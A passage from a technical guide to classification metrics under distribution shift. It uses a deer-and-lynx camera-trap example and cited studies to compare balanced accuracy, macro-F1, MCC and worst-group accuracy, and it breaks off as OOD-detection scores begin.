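F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. A class with 100% recall and 2% precision has an F1 of 0.04, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.51.

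### Combining the classes

In the formulas below, K is the number of classes and n is the number of test inputs. The formula for the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the two-class version, with lynx as the positive class. TP is the number of lynx classified as lynx, TN the number of deer classified as deer, FP the number of deer classified as lynx, and FN the number of lynx classified as deer.

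| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | (1/K) Σ R_k | If someone picks a class at random and then a photograph of that class, how likely is a correct label? |
| Macro-F1 | (1/K) Σ F1_k | How well does the classifier combine recall and precision on an average class? |
| Weighted F1 | Σ (n_k / n) F1_k | What is the F1, on average, of the class to which a random photograph belongs? |
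| Geometric mean of recalls | (R_1 × … × R_K)^(1/K) | Does the classifier recognise every class at least moderately well? |
| MCC | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)] | How strongly do the predicted labels correlate with the true ones? |
| Worst-class accuracy | smallest R_k | What is the recall on the class where the classifier does worst? |

On the running example, they give:

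| Score | Old sites | New sites | Always "deer", new sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 83.0% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.852 | 0.611 | 0.487 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.926 |
| Geometric mean of recalls | 0.816 | 0.443 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.706 | 0.234 | 0 by convention (the formula gives 0/0) |
| Worst-class accuracy | 68% | 20% | 0% |

Accuracy falls by 0.9 points and balanced accuracy by 24. The program that always answers "deer" beats the classifier on accuracy, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) proves that any classifier that ignores its input has an expected balanced accuracy of 1/K for K classes, whatever the class proportions. Macro-F1 has no such fixed baseline. The always-deer program scores 0.474 at the old sites and 0.487 at the new ones, although it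 gives the same answer at both.

Weighted F1 obscures the failure almost as much as accuracy does, since 95% of its weight goes to deer. An additional mistake can also raise weighted F1, a fault Opitz calls a lack of monotonicity. For example, if a program labels 10 deer and 10 lynx all as deer, its F1 is 0.667 for deer and 0 for lynx, so its weighted F1 is 0.333. If the test set then gains one more deer, which the program mislabels as a lynx, the F1 for deer falls to 0.645, but its weight rises from 10/20 to 11/21, and weighted F1 rises to 0.338.

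### When only the prevalence changes

Suppose the classifier had kept its old skill at the new sites, with 98% recall on deer and 68% on lynx, and only the share of lynx had changed:

| Share of lynx | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Lynx precision | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.0% | 83.0% | 79% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 96.5% | 83.0% | 64% | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
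| 1% | 97.7% | 83.0% | 26% | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.41 |

The same classifier appears to get better, get worse or stay the same, depending on the column. The movement in macro-F1 and MCC comes mostly from lynx precision. With π as the share of lynx,

lynx precision = π R_lynx / [π R_lynx + (1 − π)(1 − R_deer)]

As lynx become rarer, precision for lynx falls because there are fewer correct "lynx" labels, while the classifier still mislabels 2% of a growing number of deer as lynx. Recall stays the same because it is the share of actual lynx that the classifier labels correctly. Balanced accuracy, the geometric mean of the recalls and worst-class accuracy depend only on each class's recall, so they stay the same too.

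*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), a guide based on constructed examples, also reports that with recall held fixed in both classes, accuracy, precision, F1 and MCC changed with prevalence, while balanced accuracy did not. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) likewise concludes that F1 and MCC do not estimate performance robustly when prevalence shifts.

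A fall in macro-F1 on OOD data can therefore come from the new mix of classes, from lost skill, or from both. In the running example, the new mix alone would lower macro-F1 from 0.852 to 0.821, and the loss of lynx recall lowers it further to 0.611, so lost skill causes most of the fall. But macro-F1 is 0.17 lower in the bottom row of the table than in the top row, even though no skill was lost.

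Opitz proposes rescaling the counts so that every class has the same prevalence before computing the score. This calibration lowers macro-F1 in the example from 0.826 to 0.516 and makes it depend only on the share of each class that receives each predicted label. The calculation needs the full table of true and predicted labels (the confusion matrix), so readers can't do it if a paper reports only macro-F1.

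Balanced accuracy stays the same only if the images within each class still look the same. If the new cameras take a larger share of their lynx photos at night, lynx recall can fall because the mix of day and night images has changed.

### Scores that share a name

The name "macro-F1" refers to two different scores. The more common one, used here, averages the F1 of each class. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. At the new sites, the first is 0.611 and the second is 0.619, but Opitz cites an earlier proof by Opitz and Burst that the two can differ by as much as 0.5. "Micro-F1" equals accuracy when each input has exactly one label.

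"Balanced accuracy" can be ambiguous too. Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, define it as

½ [TP / (TP + FP) + TN / (TN + FN)]

This is the mean of the two precisions (or predictive values). In the running example, it is 87.8% at the old sites and 65.2% at the new ones, compared with 83.0% and 59.0% for the mean of the recalls. More importantly, it changes with prevalence. If the classifier kept the same recalls but the share of lynx fell from 10% to 1%, it would fall from 87.8% to 62.6%.

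Prevalence changes in several of the datasets that Singh and colleagues used to test distribution shift. In one from a bank's marketing campaigns, 11.3% of people subscribed in the base data and 19.8% in the shifted data. They report that gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, usually had the best accuracy but was among the worst on balanced accuracy. Their printed formula for balanced accuracy may be a mistake, but if they used it, this result reflects how trustworthy the models' labels were rather than how many members of the rarer class the models found.

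### Accuracy and macro-F1 on real shifts

iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset in *WILDS*, clearly shows how differently accuracy and macro-F1 can respond to the same shift. The competition that supplied its images focused on average accuracy, but Koh and colleagues chose macro-F1 instead. In their 2021 baseline, moving to unfamiliar cameras lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, or about a twentieth of its value, and macro-F1 by 16.0 points, or about a third. Across three training runs, the standard deviation at the unfamiliar cameras was 2.5 points for accuracy and 1.3 for macro-F1, so the drop in accuracy is not much larger than the variation between runs, while the drop in macro-F1 is far larger.

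A developer may also choose a different model depending on which score they use. Koh and colleagues tried Group DRO, which trains a model to minimise its loss on the training camera where it does worst. Its accuracy at the unfamiliar cameras was 72.7%, slightly above the standard model's 71.6% but well within the variation between runs. Its macro-F1 was 23.9, compared with 31.0 for the standard model. Giving every species equal weight during training did not help either, with a macro-F1 of 26.2, even though macro-F1 itself weights species equally.

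It is unclear how much of the 16-point drop reflects lost skill rather than a different mix of species. Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to the sets at random, which makes the mixes similar on average, but they warn that species proportions vary a lot between cameras. They expected the gap to persist in a comparison with a model trained on data like the test data, but left that comparison to future work. Balanced accuracy on both sets would have helped separate the two explanations.

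Later papers don't all use the same score on iWildCam. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports macro-F1 and claims that its method has the highest OOD macro-F1 among those it compares for adapting CLIP, a vision-language model. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports only accuracy, and it describes a training set of about 201,000 images from 323 cameras, while Koh and colleagues' version has 129,809 images from 243 cameras. The two papers' results are not comparable, even though both use the same benchmark name.

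*Reevaluating Automated Wildlife Species Detection* (2025) also shows a large gap between accuracy and macro-F1. A pretrained network applied to a new collection of images of 90 species had an accuracy of 62% but a macro-F1 of only 0.28. It labelled at least 90% of the images correctly for 48 species and none for 26, so the geometric mean of its per-species recalls is zero.

The study interprets the macro-F1 of 0.28 as a sign that accuracy varies between species, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Because recall is at least 90% on 48 of the 90 species, balanced accuracy is at least 48%, and with perfect precision macro-F1 would be even higher. Either many species have low precision, probably because the network mislabels other animals as them, or the average includes labels outside the 90 species, each of which adds an F1 of zero. Macro-F1 alone can't distinguish these possibilities,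 which have very different practical consequences.

Accuracy and macro-F1 can be close on OOD data. Fergus's classifier of African animals had an OOD macro-F1 of 0.902, almost identical to its accuracy. This is likely because he capped the number of images per species, which stops the most common species from dominating the average. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the two scores would be close on an ordinary season's photographs.

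### Whether every class should count the same

Researchers often justify macro scores by saying that all classes should have equal weight. Opitz collected several such statements and found that authors rarely explain what they expect equal weight to achieve. In balanced accuracy, equal class weight makes each error on a rarer class count more. At the new sites, each mislabelled lynx lowers lynx recall by 1/50 and each mislabelled deer lowers deer recall by 1/950, so one lynx error counts as much as 19 deer errors. At the old sites the ratio was 9 to 1, and if lynx made up 1% of photographs it would be 99 to 1. Nobody chose these ratios, which follow from how often the animals walked past the cameras.

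Opitz describes the same weighting as a series of bets. A bettor pays one coin for each prediction and receives n/n_k coins for a correct label of class k. At the new sites, a correct "lynx" pays 20 coins and a correct "deer" about 1.05. The classifier stakes 1,000 coins and collects 200 on lynx and 980 on deer, for a profit of 180, while the always-deer program breaks even.

Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026), in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, argue against weighting all classes equally. Their system attributes malware to one of twelve hacking groups, which each supplied between 0.9% and 26.7% of the samples. They argue that, given how the datasets were compiled, groups that are rare in the data are probably also rare in practice, so averages weighted by class size best reflect real-world performance. They also report macro scores, partly for comparison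 with earlier work. The choice makes little difference for their baseline model, which has a weighted F1 of 90% and a macro-F1 of 89%. The gap is larger for a random forest, another tree-based method, which scored 75% and 69%.

Their argument is sound if the test set has the same mix of classes as the deployment data and all errors are equally serious. Under a distribution shift, the first condition may not hold. Recall weighted by class size also adds no information, because it equals accuracy. Publishing the recall of every class is more useful than either average, since anyone who knows the class mix at a new site can estimate accuracy there as Σ π′_k R_k, where π′_k is the share of class k at that site and R_k is the published recall for that class. The estimate assumes that each class's recall is the same at the new site.

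#### Using a score to set a threshold

The weighting has larger consequences when a developer uses a score to tune the classifier and not only to report on it. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, study this case for two classes. Let f_1(x) and f_0(x) be the probability densities of an input x within the positive and the negative class. For any score M that rises with both recalls, they show that the best classifier labels x positive when

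f_1(x) / f_0(x) > δ, where δ = (∂M/∂R_0) / (∂M/∂R_1)

Here R_1 and R_0 are the recalls of the positive and negative class. The threshold δ is therefore how much a small gain in negative recall raises the metric, divided by how much an equal gain in positive recall raises it, both measured at the optimum. For balanced accuracy, both derivatives equal ½, so δ is 1 at any prevalence. In the standard case of two normally distributed classes with the same spread, δ for F1 grows without limit as the positive class becomes rarer. For MCC, it approaches a finite limit that may be very large.

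With a high threshold, a classifier rarely predicts "positive". In a simulation with 100,000 inputs, Holzmann and Klar lowered the share of positives from 30% to 1% and chose the threshold that maximised MCC each time. Recall on positives fell from 76.7% to 31.5%. When they maximised F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight, recall fell from 61.2% to 18.3%. A developer who maximises F1 or MCC, perhaps to protect a rare class, may therefore end up with a classifier that misses most examples of that class.

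Tuning for balanced accuracy has the opposite drawback, because it can raise many false alarms. In one of Holzmann and Klar's theoretical examples, the classes overlap heavily, with centres one standard deviation apart. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are positive. From their formulas, the classifier that maximises F1 finds 14 of the positives and raises about 190 false alarms, while the one that maximises balanced accuracy finds 69 and raises about 3,050. A hospital might accept that many false alarms if the follow-up test is cheap, but a ranger with one vehicle would not. Holzmann and Klar consider a threshold that ignores prevalence typically undesirable. They propose modified scores with an adjustable parameter d, one of which moves from MCC towards a rescaled balanced accuracy (twice balanced accuracy minus one) as d grows. With d = 0.1, recall at 1% positives was 70.4%.

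#### Putting a price on errors

Any choice of weights implies a penalty for each kind of error, and it may be better to state the penalties directly. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* recommends expected cost as a default score for image classification. Expected cost assigns a penalty to each kind of error and averages the penalties over all inputs. If the penalty for a missed lynx is c times that for a false lynx alert, the total penalty at the new sites is 40c + 19 for the classifier and 50c for the always-deer program. The classifier is the better choice when c exceeds 1.9. Accuracy sets c to 1 and balanced accuracy sets it to 19, so they rank the two differently.

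This version of the score depends on prevalence, which is appropriate for a fixed site. According to the same study, such scores can reflect clinical interest much better than scores that ignore prevalence. Mistakes on the rarer class are not necessarily worse, either. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) discusses feeders that would give contraceptives to invasive grey squirrels in Britain but must stay closed to protected red squirrels. Labelling a red squirrel "grey" is a worse mistake than labelling a grey one "red", however common each species is at the feeder. The precision of the label "grey" and the recall on red squirrels are therefore more informative than any average.

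### Small classes and sampling noise

Rare classes are hard to learn, and performance on them is hard to measure. Fergus cites a camera-trap study by Schneider and colleagues in which species with more than 1,000 training images had an average recall of 0.971, with a spread of 0.014. Species with fewer than 500 averaged 0.750, with a spread of 0.329. The wider spread may partly reflect real differences between species, but classes with few training images often have few test images too, so chance alone can change their recall substantially.

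Scores that depend on a rare class can be very noisy. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to sort 253 answers that Japanese companies gave to investors into five classes, from strong refusal to strong commitment. Weak commitments made up 139 of the answers and strong refusals only two. With two examples, recall on strong refusals can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so one changed answer can move worst-class accuracy by 0.5. At an accuracy of 0.5, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2) = 0.35, which is larger than the spread of 0.30 between the models.

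Chang and colleagues excluded worst-class accuracy from their main ranking under a rule, fixed in advance, that requires at least 50 examples in the class that determines a score. The exclusion was sensible, because when they ranked the models by worst-class accuracy alone, three methods of combining the rankings produced three different orders, and none ranked the model with the highest accuracy first.

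Macro-F1 passed their rule because they counted all 253 answers as its support. That seems generous, since the "strong refusal" class has only two answers but makes up a fifth of the average. If a model goes from missing both to identifying one, without any false "strong refusal" labels, F1 for that class rises from 0 to 0.67 and macro-F1 rises by 0.13. The leading model's confidence intervals reflect this sensitivity. Its accuracy was 0.617 (95% confidence interval 0.557 to 0.676), while its macro-F1 was 0.511 (0.354 to 0.639), with an interval more than twice as wide.

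#### Confidence intervals for a rare class

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For recall, the Wilson interval is a common choice because it behaves reasonably with small counts. With R as the observed recall, n_k as the number of test inputs in the class and z = 1.96, it is

[R + z²/(2n_k) ± z √( R(1 − R)/n_k + z²/(4n_k²) )] / (1 + z²/n_k)

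For lynx, 68 correct out of 100 at the old sites gives an interval of 58% to 76%, and 10 out of 50 at the new sites gives an interval of 11% to 33%. These intervals are far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain the drop. With one correct out of two, the interval is 9% to 91%, which rules out very little.

The formula assumes that the photographs are independent. Camera traps usually take several pictures in a burst, so many of the photographs may show the same lynx. Suppose the 50 lynx photographs came from ten visits of five pictures each, and the classifier got either all or none of each visit right. That leaves ten independent results, two of them correct, and the interval widens to between 6% and 51%. It then nearly reaches the interval for the old sites, which would also widen if we allowed for bursts there.

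Researchers can account for clustered data with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole cameras or visits at random, with replacement, and recomputes the score each time. Fergus resampled camera sites for his African classifier. In his British study, two models had accuracies of 91.4% and 88.8%, but the difference was no longer significant when he resampled by contributor, keeping each contributor's photographs together. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) examines the uncertainty of several scores discussed here, including MCC and macro-F1, when data are clustered.

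Resampling cannot make up for having too few examples. If a class has two members among 253 items, about 13% of ordinary bootstrap samples contain neither, and macro-F1 on those samples depends on how the software treats an absent class.

Taking the minimum over many small classes also biases worst-class accuracy downward. If a classifier has a true recall of 80% on each of ten classes, and each class has five test images, there is a 45% chance that it gets two or fewer images right in at least one class. Its worst-class accuracy would then be 40% or lower, even though no class is weak. Averages over classes don't have this bias, although they are still noisy.

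The usual remedy is to collect more examples of the rare class. Estimating a recall near 50% to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 96 independent examples. If lynx make up 5% of a site's photographs, that means labelling about 1,900 independent photographs, and if they make up 1%, about 9,600. Deliberately adding lynx photographs from the same sites takes less work and doesn't bias lynx recall, provided that nobody uses the classifier's predictions to select them. It does change precision, macro-F1 and accuracy, which then need reweighting to the site's real class proportions.

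## Worst-group accuracy and its limits

Balanced accuracy gives every class the same weight, but recall is still an average over all the photographs in a class. A class can therefore have high recall while the classifier fails on part of it. Suppose that most lynx in the training photographs stood in snow, most deer did not, and the new sites have little snow. The counts from the running example could then break down like this:

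| Group at the new sites | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deer, no snow | 928 of 930 | 99.8% |
| Deer in snow | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Lynx in snow | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Lynx, no snow | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

As before, the classifier gets 931 of 950 deer and 10 of 50 lynx correct. Overall deer recall is 98%, but the classifier labels 17 of the 20 deer in snow "lynx". At a site where half the deer stood in snow, deer recall would be about 57%.

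Two scores take account of such groups. With a_g as the accuracy in group g and G as the number of groups,

worst-group accuracy = min_g a_g and adjusted accuracy = (1/G) Σ a_g

Adjusted accuracy is the accuracy the classifier would have on a test set with the same number of inputs from each group. Here, worst-group accuracy is 2.5% and adjusted accuracy is 51.8%, compared with 59.0% for balanced accuracy and 94.1% for overall accuracy. If the groups are the classes, worst-group accuracy is worst-class accuracy and adjusted accuracy is balanced accuracy.

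The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The classifier must tell landbirds from waterbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land, so a classifier can label most of them correctly from the background alone. *Change is Hard* (Yang et al.) reports that standard training, which minimises the average loss over all training images, gave an accuracy of 84.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 69.1%. Balanced accuracy was 83.1%, so it added little information beyond accuracy.

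The gap is wider on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the groups combine hair colour with gender. Standard training gave 95.1% accuracy, 93.4% balanced accuracy, 86.9% adjusted accuracy and 62.6% worst-group accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which gives the two hair colours equal weight, is less than two points below accuracy, although the classifier mislabels more than a third of one group.

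### Guarding against every mix of groups

Worst-group accuracy also has a meaning for distribution shift. Let r_g be the error rate in group g and β_g the group's share of some future test set, as in the mixture formula from the first section. The overall error is then Σ β_g r_g. Because the shares are never negative and add up to one, this average cannot exceed the largest r_g. It equals the largest r_g when the test set consists entirely of that group. Therefore

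max over all mixes β of Σ β_g r_g = max_g r_g

A classifier that minimises worst-group error also minimises error under the least favourable mix of groups. Yang and colleagues take this objective from Sagawa and others, who also proposed Group DRO.

The guarantee assumes that the inputs within each group look the same as before, so it doesn't cover a new camera that blurs every photograph. It also accounts for mixes that may never occur, such as a site with nothing but lynx on snowless ground. If a ranger knew that lynx without snow and lynx in snow would each make up at most 10% of photographs, and deer in snow at most 20%, accuracy could fall no lower than 72.1%. That figure would be more useful for planning than the guaranteed 2.5%, but few people know such limits in advance.

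### Twenty algorithms and four kinds of shift

Yang and colleagues tested 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each algorithm, they tried 16 randomly chosen settings, then retrained with the best one using three random seeds. They trained more than 10,000 models.

To sort the datasets by kind of shift, they describe an input x by its core features x_core, which indicate the class, and an attribute a, such as snow. Bayes' rule then gives

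P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the animal itself, the second is the evidence from the attribute, and the third is the prevalence of the class. Suppose that a tenth of the training photographs show lynx and the rest show deer, and that 80% of lynx but only 1% of deer stand in snow, whatever the animal looks like. In a photograph with snow, the odds of lynx to deer are then 0.1 × 0.80 to 0.9 × 0.01, or about 9 to 1, before counting any evidence from the animal itself. These odds are correct for the training distribution but wrong where deer stand in snow as often as lynx do.

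The four basic shifts affect different parts of the formula:

| Shift | Example in the training photographs | Gains in worst-group accuracy over standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Most lynx stand in snow and most deer do not | Consistent |
| Class imbalance | Lynx are much rarer than deer | Consistent |
| Attribute imbalance | Few photographs of either animal come from the night | Small |
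| Attribute generalisation | No photographs come from rainy days | None, and some losses |

One of the strongest methods trains a network in the usual way and then retrains only its last layer on balanced data. It was tested in the hardest setting, with no group labels for training or for choosing a model. Compared with standard training, it raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds and from 41.7% to 75.8% on CheXpert, a chest X-ray collection, but lowered it from 76.8% to 74.4% on a dataset whose test images have unfamiliar backgrounds.

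To find out why, Yang and colleagues separately rebalanced the network's feature extractor and the final classifier that turns features into a label. Rebalancing the classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance. It made no difference under attribute imbalance, where rebalancing the feature extractor gained 1.1 points. Most likely, standard training had already learned useful features of the birds but gave too much weight to the background. Reweighting can correct that, but it cannot supply examples of an attribute that never appeared in training.

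A model may also have seen each attribute of a group during training but never the combination. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) removed one group at a time from the training and validation data of several benchmarks and left the test sets unchanged. With standard training, removing a group lowered average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 62.3% to 43.0%. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, average worst-group accuracy fell from 68.0% to 7.5%, while overall accuracy was still 68.4%.

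Their own method learns a separate score for each attribute and adds the scores. It can then estimate the score for a waterbird on land from the other three combinations, as a landbird on land minus a landbird on water plus a waterbird on water. This raised the averages to 78.7% on Waterbirds and 58.7% on MultiNLI. The method assumes that the attributes contribute additively, so it would be less reliable if, say, snow changed the appearance of lynx and deer in different ways.

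### Choosing which model to keep

Developers save many versions of a model during training and keep the one with the best score on validation data. Yang and colleagues compared different scores for this choice when no group labels are available. For each score, they measured how far the chosen version's worst-group accuracy on the test set fell short of the best version's. The table gives the average loss in percentage points:

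| Score used to choose | CheXpert | MetaShift | Six selected datasets | All twelve datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Worst-class F1 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Overall accuracy | 30.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 | 10.2 |

Choosing the model by macro-F1 lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.6 points across all twelve datasets, more than choosing by balanced accuracy did. The drop was 17.9 points when the model with the lowest calibration error was chosen, which was worse than choosing by overall accuracy.

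The size of the loss varies a lot. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, overall accuracy was almost as good a guide as worst-class accuracy, probably because the dataset's smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training images, compared with 0.3% in CheXpert. These results don't contradict the evidence that ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well, because that evidence concerns averages over whole test sets.

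Worst-class accuracy works well because a failing group often lowers the recall of its class, but it does not fully replace group labels. In the running example, it would lead a developer to choose a model that recognises more lynx. The failure on deer in snow would not affect the choice, because overall deer recall is already so high.

### When worst-group accuracy and precision conflict

Suppose the developers retrain the deer-and-lynx classifier so that it relies less on snow and labels more animals "lynx":

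| At the new sites | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deer, no snow | 928 of 930 | 837 of 930 |
| Deer in snow | 3 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Lynx in snow | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Lynx, no snow | 1 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 2.5% | 60% |
| Adjusted accuracy | 51.8% | 72.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.1% | 88.1% |
| Lynx recall | 20% | 64% |
| Lynx precision | 10 of 29 = 34% | 32 of 133 = 24% |

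The classifier now finds 32 lynx instead of 10, but it also raises 101 false alarms instead of 19. Most of the new false alarms are deer without snow, a group so large that each percentage point of accuracy lost adds about nine. Each point gained on lynx without snow adds only 0.4 correct labels.

Lynx recall rose by a factor of 3.2, but the share of deer labelled "lynx" rose by a factor of 5.3. Precision would therefore fall whatever the share of lynx, according to the formula in the previous section.

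Yang and colleagues found a similar conflict in real data and call it fundamental. Their measure of precision is the lowest precision of any class. Their detailed results for standard training and Group DRO, with group labels available, show that the conflict depends on the dataset:

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy | Lowest class precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 62.6 → 89.0 | 76.4 → 61.5 | 95.1 → 91.4 |
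| CheXpert | 50.2 → 74.5 | 37.6 → 28.3 | 86.9 → 78.9 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 → 70.6 | 57.8 → 49.6 | 85.4 → 81.8 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 → 78.6 | 60.7 → 70.9 | 84.1 → 88.8 |

On Waterbirds, all three scores improved together. A likely explanation is that a model can gain worst-group accuracy either by separating the classes better or just by predicting the rarer class more often. The AUROC helps distinguish these because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Here it is the probability that a random member of one class gets a higher score for that class than a random member of the other. It rose from 91.0% to 95.5% on Waterbirds but fell from 98.4% to 98.1% on CelebA, where Group DRO seems mostly to have moved the boundary between the classes.

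"Fundamental" is therefore too strong. The comparison may also overstate the conflict, because Yang and colleagues chose these models by their worst-group accuracy on the test set, which favours models that give up precision to raise it. Still, a hospital that adopted the CheXpert model with the better worst-group accuracy should expect more false findings. It should also check the model's confidence scores, since calibration error rose from 8.6% to 21.1%.

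### Groups that nobody named

Worst-group accuracy can only reveal failures in groups that someone has defined and labelled, so the result depends heavily on which groups they choose. In CivilComments, for example, a classifier must decide whether an online comment is toxic. Each group combines one of the two labels with one of eight identities that a comment may mention: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. When Koh and colleagues included the dataset in *WILDS*, they simplified its evaluation to worst-group accuracy and dropped one identity because it had too little data.

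A comment that mentions two identities counts in both groups, which isn't a problem when taking the lowest accuracy across groups. But comments that mention only disability belong to none of these groups, so a classifier could label all of them toxic without changing its worst-group accuracy. It could also fail on comments about Black women without lowering its worst-group accuracy, if it did well enough on other comments about Black people and about women.

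Treating every combination of attribute values as a group quickly becomes impractical. With m attributes of d values each, there are d^m groups, so five yes-or-no attributes give 32 groups and ten give 1,024. Most of those groups would have few or no examples.

Training methods can partly avoid the need for group labels. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) adapt models pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. They cluster the training rows of each class by how similarly the model represents them, treat the clusters as groups and minimise the loss on the worst one. They still need true group labels to check whether this worked. Methods such as OODSelect can search a test set for unnamed subsets, but people then have to work out what the selected inputs have in common.

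A team needs group labels most for its test set, which is much smaller than a training set. Labelling a few thousand test inputs by background, site or patient group is often affordable even when labelling the training data isn't.

### Small groups and wrong labels

Worst-group accuracy is noisy and tends to be too low when there are many small groups, for the same reason as worst-class accuracy. NICO++, a photograph collection used by Yang and colleagues, combines 60 classes with six settings such as grass, water and dim light, which gives 360 groups. They planned to use 50 test images per group. Yet several algorithms had the same worst-group accuracy in all three runs, either 33.3% or 25.0%, and neither is possible with 50 images. The worst groups were probably much smaller, so one photograph could change the score by several points or more.

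Researchers can merge small groups, leave them out or collect more examples. Leaving out an identity for lack of data, as Koh and colleagues did, makes the score more stable, but the score then no longer reflects failures on that identity. The groups with the least test data often have the least training data too, so the excluded group may be the one on which the model performs worst. Researchers who exclude a group should at least report its size and the number of errors the model made on it.

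Wrong labels can also make a group look bad. Suppose a share e of the labels in a two-class group are wrong at random. A classifier that is truly right on a share t of the inputs then has a measured accuracy of

(1 − e) × t + e × (1 − t)

If 30% of a group's labels are wrong in a binary task, a perfect classifier scores 70% on that group and one that is right 90% of the time scores 66%, so a ten-point difference in true accuracy shrinks to four points. If every other group scores above 70%, this group sets the worst-group accuracy no matter how good the classifier becomes. Group DRO would worsen the problem by giving the mislabelled examples extra weight in training. The risk is greatest where people disagree about the right label, as they do about whether a comment is toxic.

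Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the effect of wrong class or attribute labels. Having several people relabel a sample from the worst group is a sensible way to check for such errors. If they often disagree with the original labels, the labels should be reviewed before any work on the model.

### The other groups

Worst-group accuracy measures only the group where a classifier does worst, so a classifier with 60% accuracy in every group scores the same as one with 60% in a single group and 99% in the rest. For this reason, researchers usually report an average next to it. Mahajan and colleagues report overall, adjusted and worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, their method had the best worst-group accuracy (58.7%), but a competing method had higher overall accuracy (76.4% against 74.3%).

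Kim and colleagues report adjusted accuracy, which they call mean group accuracy, alongside worst-group accuracy. Over five tabular benchmarks, the pretrained model TabPFN averaged 73.75% adjusted accuracy and 47.94% worst-group accuracy. Their adaptation, which changes 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model), raised both, to 79.31% and 72.57% respectively.

Their simulation suggests how the adaptation works. TabPFN classifies a new row by comparing it with labelled rows and giving each one a weight. The probability of a class is the total weight of the rows with that label. When two minority groups each supplied 5% of the labelled rows, TabPFN classified a typical minority row with only 23% of the weight on rows from the same group. This share rose to 56% after adaptation, while for majority rows it fell from 97% to 64%.

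For predicting income in Massachusetts, however, the same version of the adaptation lowered adjusted accuracy from 83.01% to 79.96% and worst-group accuracy from 77.02% to 70.93%. The original model had no severe failure there, and the clusters may have matched the evaluated groups poorly. The main results also omit precision, so they don't show how many extra false positives accompany the gains on the five benchmarks.

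The worst-group accuracies that Kim and colleagues report are averages. For each attribute, such as sex, they combine its two values with the two labels to form four groups and take the lowest accuracy among them. They then average these minima over attributes, so minima of 70% and 30% for two attributes would be reported as 50%. Similarly, the 58.7% that Mahajan and colleagues report for their method on MultiNLI is an average over cases that each leave a different group out of training. In the hardest case, worst-group accuracy was 31.0%.

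## Scores for rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Recall, F1 and worst-group accuracy all need a correct label for every input, but the classifier has no correct label for a fox. It should instead reject the fox so that a person can look at the photograph. Accuracy doesn't measure this, since it stays at 75.3% whether the system rejects all 250 foxes or labels every one a deer. Researchers therefore treat rejection as a separate task, OOD detection, and measure how well a system's confidence scores separate the inputs it should accept from those it should reject.

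### Detection AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

Benchmarks usually take the inputs to accept from the classifier's original test set and the inputs to reject from a dataset of other classes. In the running example, the 1,000 deer and lynx from the new sites play the part of the ID inputs, although strictly speaking they are shifted known-class inputs. Suppose that three confidence thresholds give these counts:

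| Threshold | Known animals accepted | Foxes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 12 of 250 (4.8%) |
| Middle | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |
| Lenient | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 100 of 250 (40%) |

At the middle threshold, the system has a false-acceptance rate of 20% while accepting 90% of the known animals.

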